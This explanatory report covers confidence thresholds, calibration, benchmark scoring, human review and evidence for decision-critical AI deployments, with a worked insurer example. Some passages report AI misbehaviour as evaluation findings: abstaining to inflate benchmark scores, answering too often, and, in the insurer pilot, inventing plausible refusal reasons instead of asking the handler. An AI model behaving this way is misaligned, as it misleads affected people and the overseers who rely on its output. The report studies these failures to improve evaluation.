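If a wrong answer about eligibility costs a client £500 and a referral takes £5 of a specialist's time, the system should answer only when it is more than 99% likely to be right. At 95%, answering would cost £25 on average, five times as much as referring.

The cut-off should vary with the question. If correcting a wrong name for a government office costs £10, the cut-off is only 50%. Abstaining also has a cost, because the adviser then has to look up the answer or the client goes without one. The system should abstain only when doing so costs less than either answering or referring the case to a person.

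A test can apply the same rule through its scoring. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, a wrong answer should lose $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the cut-off. The average score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is above zero only when $p$, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than the cut-off $t$. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a 50% cut-off, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. The charity's costs also imply a 99% cut-off, because compared with a referral, a wrong answer loses £495, which is 99 times the £5 that a right one saves.

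Telling a model to answer only when it is 99% sure is unlikely to be enough, because the models that Kalai and colleagues tested answered too often even when the prompt stated a heavy penalty for wrong answers.

### Checking whether 90% means 90%

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers with a stated probability of 90% are right about 90% of the time. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) notes that calibration describes groups of predictions and doesn't guarantee that any one answer is right.

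A reliability table tests a model's stated probabilities by grouping answers by probability and showing how many in each group were right. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, tested Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, on sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories.

| Stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (41% of messages) | 97.5% |
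| 0.6 to 0.7 | 44% |
| All messages (average 0.88) | 79.5% |

Even when Jev gave a confidence of 1.0, about one answer in 40 was wrong. Allowing for sampling error, the true accuracy for such answers is probably between 95.6% and 98.5%. An organisation with the charity's costs would therefore have had to refer every message to a person.

Jev can also be underconfident. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) found that Jev's probabilities were not extreme enough when it extracted facts from Texas police crash reports. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, explains that calibration depends on the user's data as well as the model. For example, charities in Glasgow and London could send Jev the same question and get the same probability, but the answer might be right less often in one city because the rules differ.

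Users can correct the probabilities with their own labelled cases. One method, temperature scaling, uses a single number to move all the probabilities towards or away from certainty. In Islam's test, using it with 50 labelled messages reduced the average gap between Jev's stated confidence and its accuracy from 9.2 to 5.9 percentage points, and using 400 reduced the gap only slightly further, to 5.8. On the crash reports, a similar correction reduced the gap from 2.3 points to 0.7. A gap of six points may be acceptable for sorting messages, but it is far too large for a 99% cut-off.

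The charity could also choose a cut-off from labelled cases, and should not accept a default of 0.50 without checking it against them. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns every faulty conversation a 0.40 probability of failure and every good one 0.10. A cut-off of 0.30 would separate the two groups, while the default would miss every faulty conversation.

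A target for average accuracy can also hide weaker answers. Islam found that 58% to 60% of messages could skip human review under a target of 95% accuracy for the unreviewed answers. But that group includes the answers with a confidence of 1.0, which were right 97.5% of the time, so the rest must have been right only about 89% of the time. If costs justify skipping review only when an answer is at least 95% likely to be right, many of those should have gone to a person. The charity should therefore check the answers just above its cut-off separately, using cases it did not use to choose the cut-off.

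### The Brier score

The Brier score summarises the quality of the probabilities in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that an answer is right and the actual result, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. The three imaginary models below all get 80% of answers right.

| Stated probability | Actual share right | Brier score |
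|---|---|---|
| 95% on every answer | 80% | 0.18 |
| 80% on every answer | 80% | 0.16 |
| 95% on three-quarters of answers, 35% on the rest | 95% and 35% | 0.09 |

The models in the last two rows are both perfectly calibrated, but only the one in the last row helps the charity decide which cases to refer. A model can be calibrated without being able to separate its good answers from its bad ones, so a reliability table should be accompanied by a Brier score.

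A model with a good Brier score can still be poor at recognising when to ask for clarification. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with four general-purpose language models on choosing one of four actions for a patient. Jev had the lowest Brier score, but it identified only 3 of the 37 points at which the right action was to ask for clarification. A similar weakness would matter to the charity because many real questions are incomplete.

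### Decision models

Much of this evidence comes from decision models because they return a probability for each of a fixed set of options. They can answer a yes-or-no question, choose from a list or give a rating on a scale (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). The charity could use one to decide which benefit a message is about or whether the client lives in Scotland.

In *Build your own decision model*, Tahir (2026) shows how to make an ordinary language model imitate a decision model. The software blocks every token except the option labels, then reads the model's probability for each label. The model can then choose only from the listed options, but it may still choose the wrong one. Tahir warns that, without further training, the probabilities probably reflect which token is likely to come next rather than whether the answer is right. TypeSafe trains Jev's probabilities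 against outcomes for this reason.

Users also need to check which number they compare with the cut-off. According to *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026), Jev's "confidence" is its highest probability rescaled so that an even split between the options scores zero. With two options, a probability of 0.99 becomes a confidence of 0.98, so a 99% cut-off should apply to the probability.

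### The Decision Score

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced the Decision Score, which rewards both right answers and well-calibrated probabilities. If $p$ is the probability the model gives its chosen answer, and $c$ is 1 when that answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score for a question is

$$50\times\left(1+c-(p-c)^2\right)$$

A right answer at 0.9 scores $50\times(2-0.01)=99.5$. A wrong answer scores $50\times(1-0.81)=9.5$ at 0.9 and $50\times(1-0.25)=37.5$ at 0.5.

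The company describes the score as the average payoff across every possible cut-off. To see why, let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong answer 0 and a referral $t$, where $t$ is the cut-off. The system answers when $t$ is below $p$ and refers otherwise. Averaging over all values of $t$ from 0 to 1 gives

$$\int_0^p c\,dt+\int_p^1 t\,dt = cp+\frac{1-p^2}{2} = \frac{1+c-(p-c)^2}{2}$$

Multiplying by 100 gives the Decision Score. Averaging across cut-offs makes the score useful for comparing models in general, but less useful for a decision-critical deployment, because cut-offs above 99% make up only 1% of the range. Suppose two models assign 100% confidence to every answer, and one is right 99.5% of the time and the other 97%. Their scores look similar, at 99.5 and 97. But at £500 per error, they cost the charity an average of £2.50 and £15 per answer, so only the more accurate model is cheaper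 than a £5 referral.

The formula also gives 50 points to a model that puts all its probability on "I don't know", because $p$ is then zero. This is why Subquadratic's newer decision model could score higher on hard exam questions by abstaining more, even though it got fewer right.

### When the wording changes the answer

A probability is a poor basis for deciding whether to refer a case if it changes with the order of the options. AA-Symmetry tests this with 120 questions and 440 reordered, relabelled or negated variations. In the November results, Artificial Analysis found that Drex Max v1.1 kept the same answer on 91% of questions and GLiDE v1.2 on 88%. Both scores fall between those of Clef and Mammoth 27B.

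Random variation probably explains little of this inconsistency. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), a review of early evidence, reports that Jev changed only 4 of 510 labels when it received identical input twice, though Jev may vary less than other models.

In the current version, a question's symmetry score is zero if the most probable option changes. Otherwise, the question loses points according to how far that option's probability moves. A model that always gave "I don't know" a probability of 100% would get a perfect score without answering any questions. Abstention raised Mammoth's score in this way, so buyers should read symmetry scores alongside accuracy and the share of questions attempted.

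According to Artificial Analysis, Subquadratic's Snap 1.3 scored 92 in December, with "consistency" on 69% of questions. If changing the answer scores zero, a score of 92 means the model kept its answer on at least 92% of questions. The 69% figure must then be based on a stricter standard, perhaps one that also requires the probability to stay the same.

The charity could ask the model important questions in both positive and negative forms. If the model gives a 99% chance that a client qualifies and a 20% chance that the client does not, the two probabilities are inconsistent and the case should go to a specialist.

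### Estimating confidence in free text

Free text has no fixed set of options. A language model computes a probability for each token, but multiplying these gives the probability of the exact wording, not that the answer is true. Suppose a model puts 80% of its probability on the right deadline, spread evenly over 16 wordings, and 20% on a wrong deadline, spread evenly over two. Each right wording then has a probability of 5% and each wrong one 10%, so the two most likely answers are both wrong. A single probability for a long answer would also have to cover many claims of varying reliability.

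Asking a model to state its confidence doesn't reliably show when it should answer. Hume (2026), in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, points out that "90% confident" is itself generated text, so the probability of producing those words is not the probability that the answer is right. Islam cites earlier research by Xiong and colleagues that found models tend to be overconfident when they put their confidence into words.

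One substitute is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This can expose guesses, and in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 experiment it reduced errors but also removed some right answers. The method can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time, such as an old benefit rate that appears throughout its training data. The charity would also have to convert agreement into a probability, using a reliability table of its own cases, because five matching answers might be right 99% of the time on one topic and 85% on another.

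Another approach is to estimate confidence for each claim, then remove or refer the doubtful ones. If the claims are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the chance that the whole answer is right. Artificial Analysis multiplies probabilities this way for AA-Paperclip's sets of 15 short answers, which are simpler than free text. A model can be more accurate and still have worse confidence estimates. In the November results, Clef got every answer right on 36% of documents, compared with 24% for Celeris-1.1 Decision, but Clef's Brier score was worse, at 0.27 compared with 0.15.

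Long answers need very high confidence in every claim. A 40-claim answer has a 99% chance of being error-free only if each claim is about 99.975% likely to be right. If the cut-off is 99%, the charity should therefore keep automatic answers short.

A system can also check each claim against a source, as HalluHard's judge does. Its verdicts differed from human ones on about one claim in eight, but it can still reduce errors. In the previous section's worked example, the judge flagged 80 of 1,000 answers and missed five or six hallucinated ones. If the charity referred all 80, the error rate among the other 920 would be about 0.6%, down from 3.75%. That meets the 99% target on average, though some groups of answers could still fall below it.

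A decision model can check for errors and return a probability of error. Saha tested six such models on 100 logged conversations with an apartment-leasing assistant, looking for errors such as failed bookings. With suitable cut-offs, three could catch at least 80% of the known failures, with at least 80% of their flags correct. That would save reviewers time, but missing up to a fifth of failures could be unacceptable when errors are serious.

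For the charity, checking against official guidance is the most promising of these methods because it can catch mistakes the model makes consistently. But it depends on finding the right guidance, and it won't catch a missing warning unless the checker also looks for omissions.

### Whether a human reviewer catches the rest

The cost rule assumes that a referral leads to the right answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) show how AI advice can interfere with human judgement. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI model giving the advice almost always got wrong.

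In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a replication with recorded AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. The next three experiments also tested whether money changed these rates. In the paid conditions, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for saying "I don't know".

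| Experiment | Money at stake | "Don't know", no AI | "Don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: advice on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: advice on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: advice on request, with payment reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: advice on request, with payment reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
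| 4: advice shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Paying people for right answers and deducting the same amount for wrong ones led them to ask for AI advice less often and made those with access to it more accurate. In the third experiment, requests fell from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six questions. But people with AI still declined to answer far less often than people without it. Under this payment scheme, answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Paid participants with AI in that experiment got 16% of questions right and 76% wrong, losing about 6 cents per question. Those without AI lost about half a cent.

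AI advice also made people more confident. In the second experiment, without payments, average confidence was 30 out of 100 for people who had no AI advice and 76 for those who did. Payments barely reduced confidence among people with AI advice. A reviewer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that they have caught an error.

The same effect appeared in all five experiments, so the results are convincing for these questions. They are weaker evidence about specialists, because the participants were members of the public answering film trivia for small sums, and the AI was almost always wrong. A benefits specialist has training, written guidance and more reason to take care. But rare errors might be harder to notice in a system that is usually right, which these experiments did not test.

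People can also reject good advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision, while the other received none on two of the middle decisions. All the advice was sound. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

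Among people who rated their financial skills highly, 38% switched when the AI always gave advice and 53% switched when it sometimes abstained. Among everyone else, the shares were 73% and 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that constant advice tires people who trust their own judgement, because they have to keep comparing it with the AI's. The confident group had only 115 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and they were not necessarily professionals.

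Studies of radiologists also give good reason not to assume that expertise makes a reviewer reliable, although they concern diagnostic tools and not chatbots. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. In a 2022 study by Lebovitz and colleagues, radiologists in two of three departments stopped considering the AI tools' results because they found the tools too demanding to use.

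The charity can include the reviewer's errors in its cut-off. If specialists get a share $h$ of referred questions wrong, a referral costs $r+hL$, and the system should answer when

$$p > 1-\frac{r}{L}-h$$

If specialists get 2% of answers wrong, the true cost of a referral rises from £5 to £15 and the cut-off falls from 99% to 97%. The charity can estimate that error rate by mixing questions with known answers into the specialists' normal work. Questions that are difficult for the system are best for this, since specialists will receive that kind.

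Reducing the specialists' error rate is better than lowering the cut-off to allow for it. Specialists could simply write down their own answer before they see the system's. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test this, but their fourth experiment suggests that showing a draft straight away is risky, because people rarely said "I don't know" even when they hadn't asked for advice.

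## The evidence a decision-critical deployment needs

In a decision-critical deployment, people act on a model's output, and an error that nobody catches causes serious loss. Courts and governments have already dealt with errors that got past the people who were supposed to catch them.

### Failures on record

In 2023, a federal judge in New York penalised two lawyers because their brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) calls the fake citation the best-known legal mistake AI makes. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, tracks such cases in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. With a few exceptions, the database includes only decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material.

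In June 2026, the database had about 1,600 entries from 35 countries, 1,116 of them from the United States (AFP, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). By 23 November it had 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most entries involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks.

These counts can't be turned into a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people have written with AI. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". That may be right for courts, where the other side has a strong reason to look up every citation, but it is less reassuring about memos that no opponent will read.

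Robert also reports a decline during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. Part of the decline may come from delays in finding cases. The database grew by about 730 entries between mid-June and late November, while the quarterly figures suggest only about 570 new cases in that period. Charlotin was probably still adding older cases, so the counts for the latest quarters may still rise.

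Deloitte's Australian firm had a review process and still gave the government a report with invented references. According to CFO Dive, the report on the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment and cited academic papers that don't exist. Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of its roughly A$440,000 contract. The department said the substance of the report still stood.

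In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Emails released by DEWR, the employment department, show that an outside academic found the errors and that the department heard of them through a journalist's enquiry. In February 2026, the department replaced Deloitte's corrected version, published in October 2025, with one containing further corrections, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

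The third case concerns a company's liability for its model's output to the public. In January 2026, Google's search box suggested the German word for "scam" to people who typed in the name of a Munich publishing house. The AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results, then stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It had mixed in information about other companies, and none of the pages it linked to connected those companies with the publisher. The publisher and a subsidiary sued, and the regional court granted most of the injunction they sought (LG München I, 2026). Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the injunction.

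Google argued that users know they must check AI-generated text and can follow the links. The court replied that the chance to check a statement doesn't normally free its author from liability, and that an overview would lose much of its value if everyone had to verify it. The court also faulted Google for how it handled the complaint. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February and filled in the online form it sent them to, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar text. The court found that Google could have compared the overview with its sources but didn't, even after the complaint.

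Google plans to appeal. It told Foo (2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false claims*) that the case concerns "specific and narrow errors" and that the overwhelming majority of overviews are accurate. That may be true, but a low error rate did not help the publisher. Vetrugno (2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*) concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for what the system produces. An interim ruling by a regional court is limited support for such a broad conclusion, though Vetrugno also points to related rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle the question in the Hamm case.

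No patient was harmed in the triage experiment by You and colleagues, but a clinic that chose Jev for its good Brier score might have discovered only after using it with patients how rarely the model asked for clarification when it should have.

### What the rules ask for

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". Developers must declare in the instructions for use what that level is and how they measured it. *Article 9* requires them to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Under *Recital 74*, the expected accuracy also depends on the state of the art.

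The Act requires a developer to choose a threshold before testing, but none of these provisions sets its value. This is reasonable, because it would be hard to write one limit that suited every use. But a buyer can't treat compliance as proof that the error rate is low enough for their purpose. The declared figure also needs its unit, because the same system can look far more accurate per answer than per document.

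The accuracy duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. It gives late technical standards as one reason. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An organisation that buys a system in 2026 may therefore never receive the declared accuracy figure unless it asks for one in the contract.

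American guidance on medical devices also leaves the figure to be set for each product. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans in which the maker of an AI device describes changes in advance. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the changes should be specific, limited and verifiable, such as better performance for a defined group of patients. If a change can't meet the plan's acceptance criteria, the maker needs a new submission to the regulator. The guidance isn't binding, but its central idea is useful beyond medicine, because updating a language model can also make a tested system worse.

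FDA's broader draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, has an appendix on validating performance. The draft is non-binding, and an FDA agenda lists the final version among the guidance the agency plans to issue. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes the agency's request for public comment on measuring how AI devices perform.

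UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a narrower requirement in one US state, where a change to court rules requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. This check would catch an invented case, but not necessarily a real case that fails to support the argument, which was the more persistent problem for GPT-5.2 with search on HalluHard.

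### What to gather, and in what order

The rules don't set numerical thresholds, so the organisation deploying a system has to decide what is good enough. Eight pieces of evidence cover most of what it needs.

1. A tolerated error rate, worked out from the harm that an error does. It comes before any testing so that nobody can fit the limit to the result.
2. The error rate on a random sample of real cases, with its interval. The top of the interval should be below the limit, because a system can easily score below it by luck.
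3. Results for the groups and topics where errors are most likely or do most harm, with extra cases drawn from each.
4. Every-time reliability, from repeated runs and rewordings of the same cases.
5. Abstention behaviour, including on cases where the file doesn't contain the answer and the system ought to decline.
6. The share of errors that reviewers catch, measured by planting errors in their normal work.
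7. A comparison with the present human process on the same cases. The graders shouldn't know which answers came from people.
8. A plan for monitoring after release, with a rule for stopping.

Taking the steps in this order saves work, because a system that is far over the limit at the second step doesn't need a study of its reviewers. That study also has to show reviewers the kinds of error the system really makes, which the organisation learns from the earlier tests. The comparison with people comes late because it should cover the whole new process, in which the model answers some cases, declines others and has its work checked.

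People often skip the comparison with the present process because they assume they know how good that process is. They may have only a record of complaints, which misses every error that no customer noticed. If the tolerated error rate is based on present performance, an audit of past work has to come first.

### An insurer with two uses for one model

All the numbers in this example are invented. An insurer receives 200,000 home insurance claims a year. It wants a model to assign each claim one of 40 codes, such as "burst pipe" or "storm damage", which determine which team handles it. The insurer also refuses 10,000 claims a year and wants the same model to write the letters explaining why. Handlers would still decide whether to refuse a claim, record their reason in the file and check each letter.

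A wrong code usually costs £8, because somebody has to send the claim to another team. Clerks get 3% of codes wrong, and the model would save £1.40 a claim. If $e_{\text{now}}$ is the present error rate, $s$ the saving per case and $L$ the cost of an error, the new system pays for itself when its error rate $e$ satisfies

$$e < e_{\text{now}} + \frac{s}{L} = 3\% + \frac{1.40}{8} = 20.5\%$$

The insurer sets the limit at 3%, its clerks' present error rate, so that customers as a whole face no more errors than they do now. On cost alone it could accept nearly seven times as many errors, but it would keep the savings while its customers waited longer for their money.

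A false reason in a refusal letter does much more damage. The letter might cite an exclusion that isn't in the policy, or claim that the customer missed a deadline they had met. Suppose one in five customers who receive such a letter gives up an appeal that would have won £10,000. Each false letter then costs customers £2,000 on average. An audit of 1,000 past letters found two with a false reason, so the insurer sets this limit at the present rate of 0.2% too.

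| Evidence | Assigning codes | Writing refusal letters |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated rate | 3% of claims | 0.2% of letters sent |
| Measured rate before review | 1.8% (54 of 3,000) | 3% (12 of 400) |
| 95% interval | 1.3% to 2.3% | 1.6% to 5.2% |
| Worst subgroup | Subsidence: 12% wrong (36 of 300) | Unknown: at most 60 letters on any type of claim |
| No error in five runs | 97% of claims | 91% of letters |
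| Abstention | Declines 4% of claims, which clerks then code | Invented a reason for 17 of 20 files that recorded none |
| Planted errors that staff caught | 92% (184 of 200) | 70% (70 of 100) |
| Present process | 3% wrong on the same 3,000 claims | 0.2% wrong in past letters |

The results support using the model for codes, with one exception. The 1.8% error rate covers the whole new process, including the clerks' errors on claims that the model declined, and the top of its interval is below the limit. The clerks' original codes were wrong on 90 of the same claims. Old and new codes were both wrong on 24 claims, so the new process fixed 66 errors and introduced 30. This lowers the error rate by 1.2 percentage points, with an interval from about 0.6 to 1.8.

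The exception is subsidence, which the model often codes as wear and tear. The insurer's policies don't cover wear and tear, so the team that receives these claims refuses most of them. An £8 rerouting cost understates the harm to these customers, so the insurer needs a stricter limit for subsidence than the 3% it set for claims overall. It can send every claim that mentions cracks to a clerk, then test the rule on new claims to check that it catches nearly all the subsidence cases.

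The coding results could not show whether the model was accurate enough to write letters, so the insurer had to test the letters themselves. A code is one choice from 40, and an expert can mark it right or wrong in seconds. A letter makes perhaps 12 statements about the policy and the customer's claim. If each statement were wrong as often as the new process miscodes a claim, and errors were independent, about 20% of letters would contain an error. The pilot found false reasons in only 3% of letters, probably because the model had the claim file and the graders looked only for false reasons.

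In that test, the letters failed. If handlers miss 30% of false reasons, the share of all letters that reach customers with one is

$$3\% \times 30\% = 0.9\%$$

That is 90 letters a year, compared with about 20 now. Allowing for sampling error in both figures, the rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.7%, still well above the limit. Handlers would have to catch 93% of the false reasons to bring the rate down to 0.2%. Each letter would save the insurer £3 but cost its customers about £14 in extra errors.

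An overall rate would hardly show what went wrong in the 20 files without a recorded reason. The model should have asked the handler why the claim had failed, but in 17 of them it found a plausible ground in the policy and presented it as the reason. Some of those grounds might even have justified a refusal, but they were still hallucinations because nothing in the file showed that the handler had relied on them. Customers can't usefully appeal if the reason they are given isn't the one behind the decision.

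The insurer could make writing the letters a more constrained task. The model would suggest a reason from a list of approved paragraphs, a handler would choose one, and software would copy the dates and amounts from the file. The model could then no longer invent an exclusion, but it could still suggest the wrong paragraph, which would look as official as the right one. The new design therefore needs its own test, including deliberately wrong suggestions to see whether handlers catch them.

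### Monitoring and a rule for stopping

Suppose the insurer starts using the model to code claims and has an expert check 200 random claims a week. It decides beforehand to return all coding to the clerks if the expert finds ten or more errors in any week.

| True error rate | Chance of stopping in a given week |
|---|---|
| 1.8%, as in the test | 0.4% |
| 3%, the limit | 8% |
| 6% | 77% |

At the tested rate, the rule would cause a needless stop about once in five years. It would usually catch a serious failure, such as one caused by a bad update, within a week or two. A slow rise to just over 3% would trigger it after about three months on average, so the insurer should also check each quarter's total.

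This method works much less well for rare errors. The insurer sends about 190 refusal letters a week. Even if an expert rechecked every one, a rate of 0.2% would produce a false letter only every two or three weeks, and it would take many months to tell that rate from 0.4%. The insurer would need earlier signals. It could rerun a fixed set of difficult files whenever the supplier changes the model, keep planting false reasons to see whether handlers still catch them, and pause after a single serious error until somebody has checked similar letters.

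Complaints are another signal, but only if someone then compares the output with its source. Google received the publishers' complaint through its own form and, according to the court, did not make that comparison. Complaints also miss many errors. It took a specialist in welfare policy to notice the errors in Deloitte's references, and most people who receive a refusal letter don't have the policy wording to check it against.

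A stopping rule should name the person who can stop the system and describe how coding will continue the next morning. If the insurer has laid off its clerks, it can't return to manual coding, and its managers will be tempted to explain away the tenth error. The system's cost includes keeping enough trained staff to take over, and the insurer should subtract that expense from the £1.40.

The rule should also cover updates. Borrowing from the FDA's change plans, the insurer could specify which tests a new version of the model must pass and with what results. A version that fails them would need the full set of evidence again, even if the supplier describes it as an improvement.

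### Deploying before the evidence is complete

Waiting for better evidence also does harm, because the current process makes errors too. Human raters did worse than the leading models on Humanity's First Exam, and the insurer's clerks miscode 3% of claims. Each month it delays the new coding process, the insurer loses about £23,000 in savings and customers have about 200 more miscoded claims.

This argument is persuasive for codes. Another month of testing would narrow the interval slightly but would be very unlikely to change the decision. Most errors cost little, staff catch nearly all of them within days, and the insurer can go back to using clerks, so it should start the deployment, with subsidence excluded.

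The same argument fails for letters because the insurer has measured both processes, and the handlers' letters, though imperfect, are better. Before it had those measurements, it would still have been true that people also make mistakes, but that would not have helped the insurer choose between the two processes.

Errors by people and models also differ in how they spread. A handler who misunderstands the flood exclusion gets only their own letters wrong, but a model with the same misunderstanding could get every flood letter wrong in the week after a storm. One correction to the model might fix them all, whereas the insurer would have to retrain people one by one. But somebody has to notice the error first, so monitoring is more important for the model than for the handlers it replaces.

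The insurer can also collect evidence without exposing customers to the errors. Once it has improved the letters, it can have the model draft one for every refusal while customers still receive the handler's. About 1,500 letters without a false reason, less than two months' worth, would show that the rate is below 0.2%. The delay would cost about £4,500 in lost savings, plus the graders' time. Sending the present version's letters to those 1,500 customers would mean about ten extra false letters and two lost appeals, worth £20,000.

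The case for going ahead is harder to rebut when there is no human process to fall back on. Hicks points out that many people who represent themselves in court use AI because they can't get a lawyer. Their alternative to an imperfect model may be no help at all, and a long wait for better evidence would not protect them. But some checks are easy enough to use from the first day. Hicks's employer, the Free Law Project, offers free tools for checking AI's work against real court records, so a legal-aid service could refuse to show any citation it can't find in those records. That would remove most invented cases, but it would do much less about what Hicks describes as arguments that quietly hurt the client. A service that can't yet measure how often its model makes such arguments should use it only to find and explain documents, and leave the choice of argument to a person with legal training.
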